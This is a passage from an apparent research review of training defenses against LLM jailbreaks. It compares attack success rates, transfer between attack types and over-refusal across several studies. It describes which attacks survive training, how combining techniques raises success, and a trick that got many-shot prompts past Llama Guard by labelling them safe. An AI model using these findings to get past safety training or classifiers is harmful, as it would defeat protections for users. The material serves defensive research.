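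AnchorRep reduced the attack success rate of 2,000 GCG prompts from 20 source models to 1.1% or less on all five models tested. On Mistral 7B, the rate had been 36%. Over-refusal on the hard OR-Bench prompts changed by between −7.7 and +6.2 points. None of the models produced garbled answers to harmless requests, whereas Circuit Breakers, another method that alters representations, garbled 77% of such answers on Llama 3 8B. On a second over-refusal test, however, Vicuna's refusal rate rose by 12.8 points.

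Results were more mixed when the attacker could optimize directly against the defended model. Across five attacks and five models, the attack success rate fell in 21 of 25 cases and rose in none. GCG's success rate fell by 36 percentage points on Mistral, but attacks on embeddings still worked 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of TAP, which rewords requests, fell only from 50% to 42%.

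Some of the fall in ASR may come from how Wertheizer and colleagues counted successes. The defended models often gave fluent answers with nothing usable in them, such as descriptions of invented devices, and the researchers checked by hand and removed these from the count. They describe this check for the defended models, and if they did not also apply it to the original models, the comparison favors the defense.

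It is also unclear whether AnchorRep works for the stated reason. Within a model family, greater similarity went with more successful transfer of attack strings (rank correlation 0.91). Between families the correlation was negative (−0.34), yet the anchors in the final experiments came from other families. Without the similarity term, transferred attacks on Mistral still failed completely, but over-refusal rose by 32 points instead of 4. Apparently the pull towards refusal was enough to stop the attacks, and the similarity term mainly kept the model from refusing harmless requests.

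That makes tuning the largest hidden difficulty. Developers must choose the strength of the similarity term separately for each model, and on Mistral, a setting about a quarter as strong as the best one raised over-refusal by 76 points.

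## Which types fall fastest when all are given the same training?

Separate experiments on ciphers, forced openings and conversations can't show which type is easiest to train against, because they used different models, judges and training methods. A few studies apply the same procedure to many attacks, but most of them don't sort the attacks by failure mode. The groupings below are therefore an interpretation, and several attacks could reasonably be grouped differently.

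### One DPO recipe for twenty attack styles

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues built the Egida dataset from 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics. They put each request into 20 attack styles, which gave 61,830 prompts including the plain versions. They used eleven styles for training and the other nine for testing, and the two sets had no topics in common.

They then used DPO to train a small and a large model from each of two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The training data paired each model's own unsafe answers (between 2,153 and 6,410 per model) with safe answers from two unrelated models. On the new styles and topics, the average attack success rate fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Three models achieved most of that reduction within about 2,000 examples, while Qwen 7B kept improving roughly in line with the amount of data.

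Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimated that the largest of the main runs cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones. The project's 270 DPO runs took 45 hours in total, while the safety tests to check whether the training had worked took more than 1,000 hours.

The paper's summary says that the most successful attack style ended at a success rate of around 5%, but this can't be true of all four models. The model card *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Egida DPO* lists an attack success rate of 47.1% for the original Qwen 7B on the Egida test. Even a fall of 30 points would leave the average across attack styles at about 17%. Model family mattered more than size here. After training on 1,000 examples, the small Llama was already safer than the large Qwen.

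Attack success rate (ASR) varied much more by attack style than by topic. The hardest styles also differed between models, even within the same family.

This result doesn't support sorting attacks by type, because nearly all nine styles in the test set exploit competing objectives, which is a single type under Wei and colleagues' split. The styles are a well-known role-play prompt, a classroom scenario, and seven templates that combine role play, limits on the output and claims of special privilege. None is a cipher or a rare language. The large differences between styles are therefore differences within one type.

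Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also varied the number of styles in the training data, from one to the full set, and the number of topics, from one to six. More variety lowered the ASR in some runs, but not significantly, and the amount of data had a stronger effect. The training styles included both types, with past-tense questions and requests embedded in code as examples of one and rules against certain words as an example of the other. But the experiment counted styles rather than types, so a set of four styles might have covered both types or only one.

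Training on more data also made some models refuse more harmless prompts. Llama 70B became the safest of the four models and the most prone to refuse. With close to 4,000 examples, it refused over 20% of the harmless prompts in both parts of OR-Bench. Its free-form answers also overlapped far less with the correct ones, although its multiple-choice scores stayed about the same. The other three models stayed roughly stable in the main runs. In larger runs, Llama 8B's refusals peaked at 50,000 examples, reaching about 35% on the full OR-Bench set and 70% on the hard subset. Qwen 72B's refusals did not rise like this, even at 100,000 examples.

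Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend against replacing part of the training data with general preference data, because doing so made the models less safe at every proportion tested. However, they judged the mixtures only by attack success. In the past-tense experiment, ordinary conversations in the training data kept over-refusal down, so a developer who follows this advice may get a model that resists more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests.

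### One example of each attack

A different kind of test measures how quickly a developer can respond to an attack that has just appeared. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this, RapidResponseBench. The paper's best defence leaves the chat model unchanged and trains a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, to screen each prompt first and block any that looks like an attack.

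The benchmark has six attack strategies:

| Strategy | What it does | Altered version in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks for an agreeable opening |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |
| PAIR | Has a second model reword the request | Adds translation and misspelling |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a task, such as completing a program | Uses a different task |
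| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with invented exchanges | Adds more exchanges |
| Crescendo | Escalates over a conversation | Encodes the user's messages |

Peng and colleagues themselves describe Skeleton Key as a competing-objectives attack. Cipher is the plainest case of mismatched generalization in the set.

The training was nearly equal across strategies. For each one, Peng and colleagues started with as few as one successful example and used Llama 3.1 70B to generate up to 1,000 variants of it for other harmful requests. They fine-tuned the classifier for one pass on these 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts from real users. They then set its threshold so that the whole system refused as often as before.

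Averaged over three chat models, the attack success rate (ASR) fell more than 240-fold on the original strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. Much of this drop came from the variants. The average ASR over both tests was 12% without them and about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy.

These averages limit how much the types can have differed. A 240-fold fall leaves an average ASR of at most 0.42%, whatever the starting rate. The average covers six strategies, so even if Cipher accounted for every remaining success, its own rate would be no higher than about 2.5%. The same is true of Skeleton Key, so both fell almost to zero from a single example each. The types could have differed much more on the altered versions, where a 15-fold fall allows an average of up to 6.7%, so one strategy could still have worked as much as 40% of the time.

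The number of variants was equal, but their quality varied. Among the failures that Peng and colleagues print, one cipher variant decoded to a muddled question, and one Skeleton Key variant asked for instructions for a harmless warning device. If the classifier learned from such examples, it was learning to recognize the form of the attack, since they contained little harmful content.

That may be all it needed. Another defence in the study, a list of text patterns written by a language model, also cut the ASR of the original strategies more than 15-fold after one example, even though pattern matching involves no judgment of harm. The list did much worse on the altered versions.

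The check for side effects would probably have missed this problem. It used ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, few of which are likely to contain ciphers, so blocking every cipher would hardly have changed a classifier's score.

### Thirteen attacks before and after the same fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues came closest to answering this question. They tested 13 attacks on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then fine-tuned both models with the same method, Circuit Breakers, and reported how much each attack's success rate fell. Circuit Breakers alters the internal representations that lead to harmful output instead of teaching the model to write refusals. The researchers also tested the original models with a version of Llama Guard filtering the prompts.

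Each cell in the table lists Llama first and Mistral second. A fall of 90% means the attack lost nine tenths of its original success rate.

| Grouping | Attack | ASR before | Fall after fine-tuning | Fall with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | LLM-Adaptive (template and optimized string) | 97% / 91% | 90% / 90% | 100% / 99% |
| Competing objectives | GPTFuzzer (altered jailbreak templates) | 23% / 85% | 87% / 97% | 96% / 98% |
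| Mismatched generalization | MultiJail (other languages) | 47% / 48% | 78% / 86% | 72% / 87% |
| Mismatched generalization | CipherChat (ciphers) | 21% / 68% | 100% / 60% | 22% / 90% |
| Mismatched generalization | Flip (reversed text) | 20% / 26% | 77% / 71% | 95% / 96% |
| Mismatched generalization | BON (many random text changes) | 11% / 23% | 91% / 94% | 100% / 98% |
| Mismatched generalization | DrAttack (request split into parts) | 16% / 25% | 97% / 23% | 67% / 56% |
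| Mismatched generalization | CodeAttacker (request inside code) | 58% / 73% | 29% / 80% | 93% / 96% |
| Rewording | PAIR | 37% / 80% | 76% / 47% | 0% / 25% |
| Rewording | AutoDAN-Turbo | 40% / 62% | 90% / 83% | 0% / 31% |
| Rewording | PAP (persuasion) | 39% / 60% | 96% / 68% | 36% / 33% |
| Both types | ReNeLLM | 66% / 91% | 61% / 69% | 27% / 59% |
| Multi-turn | ActorBreaker | 68% / 76% | 24% / 63% | 52% / 21% |

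On average, the two competing-objectives attacks fell by 88% on Llama and 93% on Mistral, while the six attacks that use an unfamiliar form fell by 79% on Llama and 69% on Mistral. Competing-objectives attacks therefore look somewhat easier to train against.

Those averages deserve little weight, though, because the falls for the six unfamiliar forms vary widely, from 29% to 100% on Llama and from 23% to 94% on Mistral.

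How much an attack's success falls depends at least as much on the model as on the attack. Fine-tuning eliminated the cipher attack on Llama but left it with 40% of its original success on Mistral. Splitting the request into parts lost nearly all its success on Llama but less than a quarter on Mistral, and the pattern was reversed for hiding the request in code. Across all 13 attacks, the rank correlation between the drops on the two models was −0.05, so the order on one model did not predict the order on the other.

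The grouping is also fragile. LLM-Adaptive relies partly on an optimized string, and taxonomies disagree about where such strings belong. If LLM-Adaptive is classified elsewhere, only one attack remains in the group.

The attacks also did not receive equal effort. On Llama, LLM-Adaptive used about 444,000 tokens per harmful request, while CodeAttacker used about 900. Each model had a single round of training, so the results cover only one amount of training for each attack and do not show how many examples are needed to reach a target.

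### Adjusting for the starting rate

A percentage fall can mislead when attacks start from different rates. The log-odds formula suggests a better scale, because a given reward gap multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor wherever they start. If an attack's success rate is $a$ before training and $b$ afterwards, training has divided its odds of success by

$$\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}$$

On Llama, LLM-Adaptive's success rate fell from 97% to about 10%, and GPTFuzzer's fell from 23% to about 3%. Both rates fell by roughly nine tenths, but the odds of success fell by a factor of about 290 for LLM-Adaptive and 10 for GPTFuzzer.

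On Mistral, this adjustment strengthens the case that competing objectives are easier to train against. The odds of success fell by a factor of about 220 for GPTFuzzer and 100 for LLM-Adaptive, and by no more than about 25 for any other attack. The Llama results are more mixed. LLM-Adaptive had the largest measurable fall, but GPTFuzzer's odds fell less than those of persuasion (a factor of 42), split requests (36) and two other attacks. The cipher attack had no successes left after training, so its fall could not be measured this way.

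This is weak evidence that the type matters, and it depends on two attacks. Small changes in a rate near 0% or 100% also change the odds a lot. If LLM-Adaptive had started at 95% instead of 97%, its factor on Llama would have been about 170.

An attack's starting success rate doesn't reliably predict its percentage fall either. On Llama, attacks with higher starting rates tended to fall by a smaller percentage (rank correlation −0.58), but on Mistral there was almost no relation (0.07).

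The same training can affect attacks differently even when they share a mechanism. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies prompts that break off partway through a text, so that a refusal would interrupt a natural continuation. This is close to a pure case of competing objectives. After refusal training on three categories of these prompts, attacks from most of the other categories became more effective. The training also helped more against complete prompts than against the incomplete ones used in training.

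### Why a separate classifier ranks attacks differently

The ranking of jailbreak types by how much they fall is much more consistent across the two models with Llama Guard than with fine-tuning, with rank correlations of 0.82 and −0.05 respectively. This is partly because the same classifier guarded both models, whereas fine-tuning changed two different networks.

The classifier cut the success of attacks that look strange (reversed text, random changes and requests inside code) by at least 93% on both models. But it cut the success of the three rewording attacks, which use ordinary language, by no more than 36%. Fine-tuning Llama cut the success of those three by 76% to 96%.

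A classifier's task is easier in one respect, because it only has to output a label, and a demand for an agreeable opening doesn't make the correct label less likely. But conflicting instructions can still affect Llama Guard, because it is itself a language model. In RapidResponseBench, the ordinary many-shot attack never got past the classifier. Peng and colleagues made the attack work by adding to each invented exchange a claim that the message was safe, and the classifier tended to label the message accordingly.

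An input classifier also has to accept or reject a request before the model responds. The harm in a reworded request may only become clear once the response begins, and a fine-tuned model can still stop at that point.

Training a separate classifier also can't damage the chat model's mathematics or writing, and a developer can adjust the classifier's threshold afterwards without retraining anything. Using a classifier to block a whole form of input, such as ciphers, therefore does little lasting harm, whereas a chat model that learns to refuse every cipher has lost an ability. For these reasons, the near-total success of one-example training in RapidResponseBench is poor evidence about how many examples the chat model itself would need.

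### What developers' own training leaves behind

Tests of released models indicate which attacks still work after safety training, but not how much training each attack received. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, on 264 harmful requests. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.1% of the plain requests and 18.7% of the same requests with a jailbreak applied.

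The attack categories fall into two clear groups, and each group contains both failure modes:

| Attack category | Likely failure mode | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Role play and templates | Competing objectives | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas (structured formats) | Mismatched generalization | 32.8% |
| Direct orders to override the rules | Competing objectives | 12.0–14.9% |
| Encodings and unusual characters | Mismatched generalization | 12.0–14.9% |
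| Small changes to the text (two categories) | Mismatched generalization | 12.0–14.9% |

Maple and colleagues draw a different distinction, suggesting that attacks succeed more often when they place the request in a legitimate-looking context or a structured format than when they only change its surface form. They also warn that encoded requests may succeed less often because some models can't decode them, rather than because of safety training.

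The judge's errors are a larger concern. On a sample with human labels, it flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. At that error rate, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give unsafe answers 37.9% of the time on the benchmark, yet every category scored below that. The sample must have been harder to judge than the benchmark as a whole, so its error rates can't be used to correct the results by category.

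Xu and colleagues' tests of older models show a similar pattern. Between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and its later reasoning model o1-mini, the attack success rate (ASR) of LLM-Adaptive, a competing-objectives attack, fell from 95% to 0%. The ASR of translated requests, a case of mismatched generalization, fell from 68.5% to 2%. Requests hidden in code fell only from 49.5% to 33%, ReNeLLM from 83% to 68.5%, and the multi-turn attack from 70% to 53%. The two models differ in much more than safety training, so these drops can't all be credited to it.

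The attacks that still work after training mostly hide a harmful request inside something the model is supposed to help with, such as completing a program, filling in a table or continuing a conversation. This feature appears in both failure modes, and on this evidence it is a better guide than failure mode to how much training an attack will take to stop. Ciphers are an exception on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where they succeeded 42.5% of the time, second only to ReNeLLM, which was again the most successful attack at 79.5%. On o1-mini, ciphers succeeded 0.5% of the time. A developer would learn more about how much training is needed from a small trial on their own model than from the attack's type.

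## Does training against one type protect against the others?

Training against one type of jailbreak can give almost no protection against another. The clearest example is R2D2, which was trained against GCG strings. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense experiment, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 23% for direct requests to 98% across 20 past-tense rewordings. Future-tense rewordings raised it to 94%. Both rates were the highest among the eight models in their main comparison.

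According to the other two judges, R2D2's attack success rate on past-tense requests was 56% and 79%, and GPT-4o did slightly worse than R2D2 under the judge that gave the 56% figure. But under all three judges, rewording requests in the past tense more than doubled R2D2's attack success rate.

Training on strings may still have given R2D2 some protection against rewording, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't test Zephyr, the model it is based on, without the adversarial training. R2D2 was also weak even against direct requests, while none of the other seven models answered more than 6% of them. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, R2D2's training method cut the success rate of PAIR, which rewords requests, from 29.9% to 19.4% on Llama 3 8B. Training on strings can apparently give some protection against rewording, but far too little to meet a 5% target.

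OpenAI's models show a similar gap. According to one of the judges, strings optimized on Vicuna worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Rewording the requests as past-tense questions worked on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. Whatever OpenAI changed between the two models largely stopped the strings but not the rewordings. In an older case, Claude v1.3 resisted nearly all role play but not other techniques.

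### Training on plain requests

Transfer can also be nearly complete. In *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a defence on 15 harmful requests without jailbreaks and 15 harmless requests. It rejected an average of 96.44% of harmful prompts from nine kinds of attack across five models. Training on a mixture of three kinds of attack gave 96.58%. Without any defence, the models rejected about 71%.

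The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the strength of its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. If $o$ is a head's output at one token, the method replaces it with $\alpha o$, where

$$\alpha=\exp\left[\lambda\tanh\left(\frac{q^{\top}w}{\sqrt d}+b\right)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the head's query, a list of $d$ numbers that helps determine which tokens the head draws information from. Training sets $w$ and $b$, and Obidov and colleagues chose $\lambda=\ln 5$. Since the tanh function lies between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ lies between 1/5 and 5, so a head can become at most five times weaker or stronger. Training also selects which fifth of the heads to adjust, and the method adjusts them only while the model reads the prompt.

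The model is trained to respond to each harmful prompt with the kind of refusal it already gives, and to each harmless prompt with its own answer. The method therefore strengthens an existing ability to refuse, which may be why so few examples are enough.

Obidov and colleagues also trained versions on human-written jailbreaks alone and on GCG strings alone, so we can calculate how well each kind of training transfers. The table shows their results averaged over the five models. Every harmful prompt that a model did not reject counts as a success for the attacker.

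| Harmful training examples | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG strings | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.6% | 42.8% | 30.5% | 51.1% |
| 15 plain requests | 0.7% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 15 GCG strings | 0.9% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 7.7% |

Training on GCG strings gave 88% as much protection against human-written jailbreaks as training on those jailbreaks directly. Training on human-written jailbreaks gave 98% as much protection against GCG strings as training on GCG strings did. Training on plain requests gave about 90% as much protection against either attack as training on that attack.

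These results don't come from refusing everything. The version trained on plain requests answered 98.52% of ordinary requests, compared with 99.08% without the defence. It refused 10.32% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 8.64%.

The nine attacks covered a narrow range, however. Six searched for optimized strings, and the other three were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and PAIR. Ciphers, translation and past-tense questions weren't tested separately, so the result doesn't contradict R2D2's failure.

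The attacks in the main test apparently also came from a fixed set of prompts. When Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR again, directly against models defended with plain requests, GCG succeeded 11.1% of the time and PAIR 18.5%. These rates are two to three times those in the table, but well below the rates without a defence.

The number of attempts also explains part of the contrast with R2D2. If every request has the same chance of success and attempts are independent, a 6.3% chance per attempt becomes about 73% over 20 attempts, the number used against R2D2.

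The design of the defence mattered more than the choice of attacks to train on. ASGuard, an earlier method that also rescales attention heads, rejected about 79% of attacks after training on the same mixture of 30 examples. Obidov and colleagues' own method rejected 96.58% of attacks when each head's scaling factor depended on the input, but 82.87% when the factor was fixed.

After standard supervised fine-tuning on the mixture, the models rejected 96.14% of attacks but answered only 24.64% of ordinary requests. MMLU scores fell to about 24% on four of the five models, roughly what guessing would give. The training damaged the models so badly that these results can't show how well normal fine-tuning transfers.

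### Checking the answer instead of the prompt

Jailbreaks disguise requests in many ways, but the harmful answers requested may be very similar. Answer-Then-Check, the method in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, uses this similarity by training a model to briefly summarize the answer it would give, check the summary against a safety policy, and then answer or refuse. The developer can hide the summary and the check from the user.

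The training set has 80,426 examples. More than half are harmless requests, including 29,072 written like jailbreaks. Most of the actual jailbreaks come from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Others come from PAIR, a persuasion attack and GPTFuzzer, which alters existing jailbreak templates.

To see whether this wider mix helped, they trained another copy of Qwen2.5 7B on the WildJailbreak part alone. Neither training set contained examples from TAP or ReNeLLM, so both were held-out attacks. The table shows ASRs measured with the HarmBench classifier.

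| Training | Examples | TAP (held out) | ReNeLLM (held out) | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.5% | 73.8% | 62.9% |
| WildJailbreak, ordinary answers | 262,000 | 52.1% | 24.3% | 0.6% |
| WildJailbreak, Answer-Then-Check | 63,000 | 21.1% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Wider mix, Answer-Then-Check | 80,000 | 9.9% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

Adding the three attack methods to the training mix more than halved the success rates of both held-out attacks. With Llama Guard as a second judge, the rates were higher but still fell by over 40%. The wider mix had 27% more data as well as more variety, so this comparison alone can't separate their effects.

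The held-out attacks also partly resembled attacks in the training data. TAP, like PAIR, uses a second model to keep rewriting the prompt, and the wider training mix contained 3,359 harmful PAIR examples. ReNeLLM also rewords the request before hiding it in a task. The improvement is therefore good evidence of transfer between related attacks, but weaker evidence of transfer between types.

For TAP, the Answer-Then-Check format helped more than the wider mix. It cut the attack success rate from 52.1% to 21.1% with about a quarter as many examples as ordinary fine-tuning. The older examples also had answers from a different model, so the format may not account for the whole drop.

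However, the new format did much worse than ordinary answers on GPTFuzzer. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* describes the format as better on every attack, but these figures contradict that. The ASR fell back to 4.2% once the training data included GPTFuzzer, even though only 355 of the added examples were harmful prompts from that method. Even when the model checked its answer, it still needed direct examples of an attack that the general training had missed.

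Reinforcement learning with prompts from the same dataset reduced TAP's attack success rate from 9.9% to 0%, while ReNeLLM's stayed at 3.2%. The variety of attacks in the data had not changed, so this is further evidence that transfer depends on the training method.

### Can 500 examples be enough?

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 7B on random samples of 100 to 5,000 examples from the full dataset. They report that training on 500 examples gave results comparable to training on all 80,426.

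This test provides little evidence about new attacks because it left out TAP and ReNeLLM. It used plain requests, PAIR, persuasion and DeepInception, which nests the request in fiction. Of the three jailbreaks, only DeepInception was missing from the methods added to WildJailbreak, and training on WildJailbreak alone had already brought DeepInception's attack success rate close to zero.

A random sample also keeps most of the variety. On average, 500 examples would include about 94 harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's styles, 25 persuasion prompts, 21 from PAIR and two from GPTFuzzer. The experiment used about 160 times less data but still covered several kinds of attack. Training also made 15 passes through the small samples, compared with two through the full set. The result suggests that a developer needs few examples of each kind of attack, but it doesn't show that one kind would be enough.

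### Attacks in combination

An attacker can use several techniques in one prompt. In 2023, Wei and colleagues combined simple techniques in three ways and tested each combination on their 32 curated requests.

| Attack | GPT-4 ASR | Claude v1.3 ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Rules against refusing | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Restrictions on style | 22–34% | 9–25% |
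| Request for an encyclopedia article | 38–50% | 0% |
| Opening, rules and Base64 | 56% | 66% |
| The same, with a style restriction | 69% | 84% |
| The same, with website content and formatting rules | 94% | 81% |

The largest combination worked about as well on 317 other requests, succeeding on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. The combinations didn't work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because it couldn't follow such complex prompts.

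Combinations are strong partly because they have several chances to succeed. If the opening, the rules and Base64 worked independently on GPT-4, at least one would work on about 61% of requests, slightly more than the 56% for the three combined. The same calculation for all five techniques gives 81% to 87% on GPT-4 and 52% to 60% on Claude, compared with 94% and 81% for the largest combination. These estimates are probably too high, because a request that fails with one technique is likely to fail with others. The techniques therefore seem to reinforce one another in the largest combination, especially on Claude.

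A model can also resist each jailbreak on its own but fail when they are combined, and the log-odds formula shows how. In the earlier invented example, a forced opening lowers the reference odds of refusal from 1:100 to 1:10,000, and only half of the reward gap learned in plain language carries over to a cipher. The plain-language gap is 9.2β before further training.

| Further training | Forced opening | Cipher | Both together |
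|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| Forced openings in plain language | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| Plain requests in the cipher | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| Both of these, separately | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Forced openings in the cipher as well | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the fourth row, the model has learned a gap of 13.8β for forced openings in plain language and 9.2β for requests in the cipher. Each gap is large enough to limit the attack in its own training data to a 1% success rate. But resisting a forced opening in the cipher requires a gap of 13.8β in the cipher, which nothing in the training data taught, so the combined attack works half the time.

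The example assumes that the stronger lesson about openings doesn't fully carry over to the cipher. If it did, training against each attack separately would be enough. A developer can find out whether it does only by testing the attacks together, because the success rates for the separate attacks would be the same either way.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* reports a small test of combined attacks on Llama 3.1 8B after Answer-Then-Check training. Prefilling an empty summary, so that the model had nothing to check, worked on only 1.3% of plain requests. PAIR prompts prepared on another model worked 10.2% of the time, and adding the prefilled summary raised this to 21.7%. Adding it to persuasion prompts raised their success rate only from 3.2% to 4.2%. Some techniques therefore reinforce each other much more than others do, which can't be inferred from how well each works alone.

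Training on every combination of jailbreak techniques isn't practical. Twenty techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, before counting different ways to carry out each one. This is why Wei and colleagues suggested that combinations may be the hardest attacks to defend against.

### A dictionary of attack skills

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (ICLR 2026) proposes a way around this, based on the hypothesis that most new jailbreaks recombine techniques from older ones. If so, a model trained on enough combinations of the basic techniques should also resist attacks that nobody has published yet.

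The researchers used an automated process to extract "adversarial skills" from 32 attack papers published over two years. They then compressed the skills into a smaller dictionary. Sparse dictionary learning, the general technique, represents each item as a list of numbers $x$ and typically looks for a dictionary $D$ and weights $a$ that minimize

$$\lVert x-Da\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

The first term measures how badly the dictionary reproduces the item. The second penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so each item becomes a mixture of a few entries. For example, the dictionary might represent a new attack as a persona, an encoding and a rule about format. Language models wrote a readable description of each entry.

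Skills from earlier papers could explain later attacks, and the explanations improved as the dictionary of skills grew. The researchers then trained models on varied combinations of these skills instead of on separate examples of known attacks. They report that this substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, while keeping over-refusal low.

The approach addresses the gap left by separate training by teaching the model to refuse when several techniques appear together. It also requires fewer assumptions about the next attack, because the same entries can appear in many attacks.

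But an attack can use old skills and still be new to the model. A single entry for encoding a request could describe every cipher. In the experiment in *Harmful Prompt Laundering*, however, training on one encoding gave much less protection against new encodings, and none against one of them. A developer would therefore need varied examples of each skill as well as varied combinations of skills.

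### Variety or volume?

The evidence is mixed on whether developers should collect more kinds of attack or more examples. In the Egida experiments, the amount of data mattered more than the number of attack styles. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* instead found that covering more skills was key and that more data alone was not enough.

The studies also use "unseen" to mean different things:

| Study | Unseen attacks in the test | Related attacks in training | What helped |
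|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | New prompt templates, on new topics | Other templates, some from the same attack family | Mainly more examples |
| Obidov and colleagues | Five string searches and PAIR | GCG strings, in some versions | More examples |
| *Reasoned Safety Alignment* | TAP and ReNeLLM | PAIR and WildJailbreak | More kinds and more examples together |
| *Adversarial Déjà Vu* | Attacks outside the training data, including multi-turn ones | Combinations of earlier skills | More kinds |

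Egida's test was the least demanding in this respect. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used different styles for training and testing, but both sets included styles from ReNeLLM. The ReNeLLM training styles put requests in code or in LaTeX, a document format, and the test style put them in a classroom scenario. The full training set also had instructions to behave badly and rules against certain words, which resemble parts of the role-play templates in the test. Because so many techniques in the two sets were related, the test styles may have differed little from what the model had already seen in training.

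The new topics may also have hidden some of the benefit of training on varied attack styles. If a model failed because it didn't recognize a subject as harmful, training on more styles would not have helped. The researchers also chose the test styles partly because they were hard for the original models, so the results may not apply to an average new attack.

Obidov and colleagues' results also favour volume, but at a much smaller scale. With a mixture of three kinds of attack, doubling the training set from 30 to 60 examples cut the share of successful attacks from 3.4% to 1.3%, and doubling it again cut the share to just under 1%. At 30 examples, training on the mixture instead of plain requests alone made no clear difference. The best version at that size was trained only on human-written jailbreaks, and 1.7% of attacks succeeded against it. Those jailbreaks may have used several techniques,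 so a dataset with a single category isn't necessarily less varied.

Beyond some point, more examples of the same attacks add little protection. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested this on models that process each token with only some of their subnetworks. In most settings, training on a quarter to a half of the jailbreak examples protected about as well as training on the full set, although results varied more for persuasion. In the Egida experiments, three of the four models achieved most of their improvement within about 2,000 examples.

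Most of the improvement on TAP and ReNeLLM probably came from the variety of the added examples. Training on 63,000 WildJailbreak examples was probably already far past the point where another 17,000 of the same kind would more than halve an attack's success rate. The case would be stronger if the researchers had cut the wider mix to 63,000 examples before comparing it with WildJailbreak alone. WildJailbreak is itself varied, so the experiment shows the benefit of adding methods to a mixture rather than of replacing one method with several.

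Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, offer further evidence that variety helps. They altered harmful requests using six methods, including ciphers, code, rare languages, past-tense wording and personas. For each request, they chose one altered version at random and used it if it got past Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning Llama on the resulting 18,773 examples gave an ASR 20% lower than fine-tuning on the best rival dataset. In their ablations, variety in vocabulary, harmful intent and jailbreak tactics each contributed substantially to safety.

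The compared datasets also differed in their requests and answers, so we can't attribute the whole 20% difference to variety. The scores come from general safety benchmarks, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, rather than from tests with attack methods kept out of training. They therefore support the claim that varied data makes a model safer overall more strongly than the claim that it protects against a new type of jailbreak.

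The two sides of the dispute are mostly describing different stages of training. More data usually helps when the training set has only a few dozen or even a few hundred examples. Once the model has learned to refuse the attacks in that data, the best additions are attacks that still succeed, especially ones that use a technique missing from the data. For example, GPTFuzzer's success rate was still about 25% after training on the 63,000 WildJailbreak examples, but it fell sharply once the data included a few hundred GPTFuzzer prompts.

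None of these experiments directly measures transfer between Wei and colleagues' two types of jailbreak. That would require training one model only on plain forced openings and another only on plain ciphers, with the same number of examples, then testing each model on both attacks and on their combination. The tests would also need harmless requests in each form, to check that the models don't simply refuse every request in that form.

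## What does this training do to harmless requests and general ability?

Training against jailbreaks can make a model refuse harmless requests, answer them less well, or get worse at tasks such as mathematics. These problems have different causes in training, and a test for one can miss the others.

### How refusal spreads

Over-refusal arises because different prompts depend on many of the same weights. Suppose one training step, with learning rate $\eta$, teaches a model to refuse a harmful prompt $x$. The log-probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ then changes by roughly

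$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(\text{refuse}\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(\text{refuse}\mid x)$$

which is large and positive when the same changes to the weights $\theta$ make refusal more likely on both prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a related measure throughout safety training, using harmful prompts, harmless prompts that look harmful, and ordinary instructions. The link between the harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes was particularly strong. The measure has no sign, so it shows how strongly one prompt affects another but not in which direction.

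Part of the link between safety training and over-refusal comes from harmless wording in harmful training examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the example of "inject", "drop" and "execute", which look risky in a safety dataset but are routine in database code. The paper's method extracts such wording from the harmful data and builds harmless training requests around it. These requests gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than Alpaca, a generic instruction dataset, and could do so with far fewer harmless examples.

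The content of the training answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split refusals into the statement that declines and the explanation that follows, and found that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. These findings only partly explain false refusals, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing methods offer little understanding of why models trained on correct labels reject harmless requests.

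### Harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks

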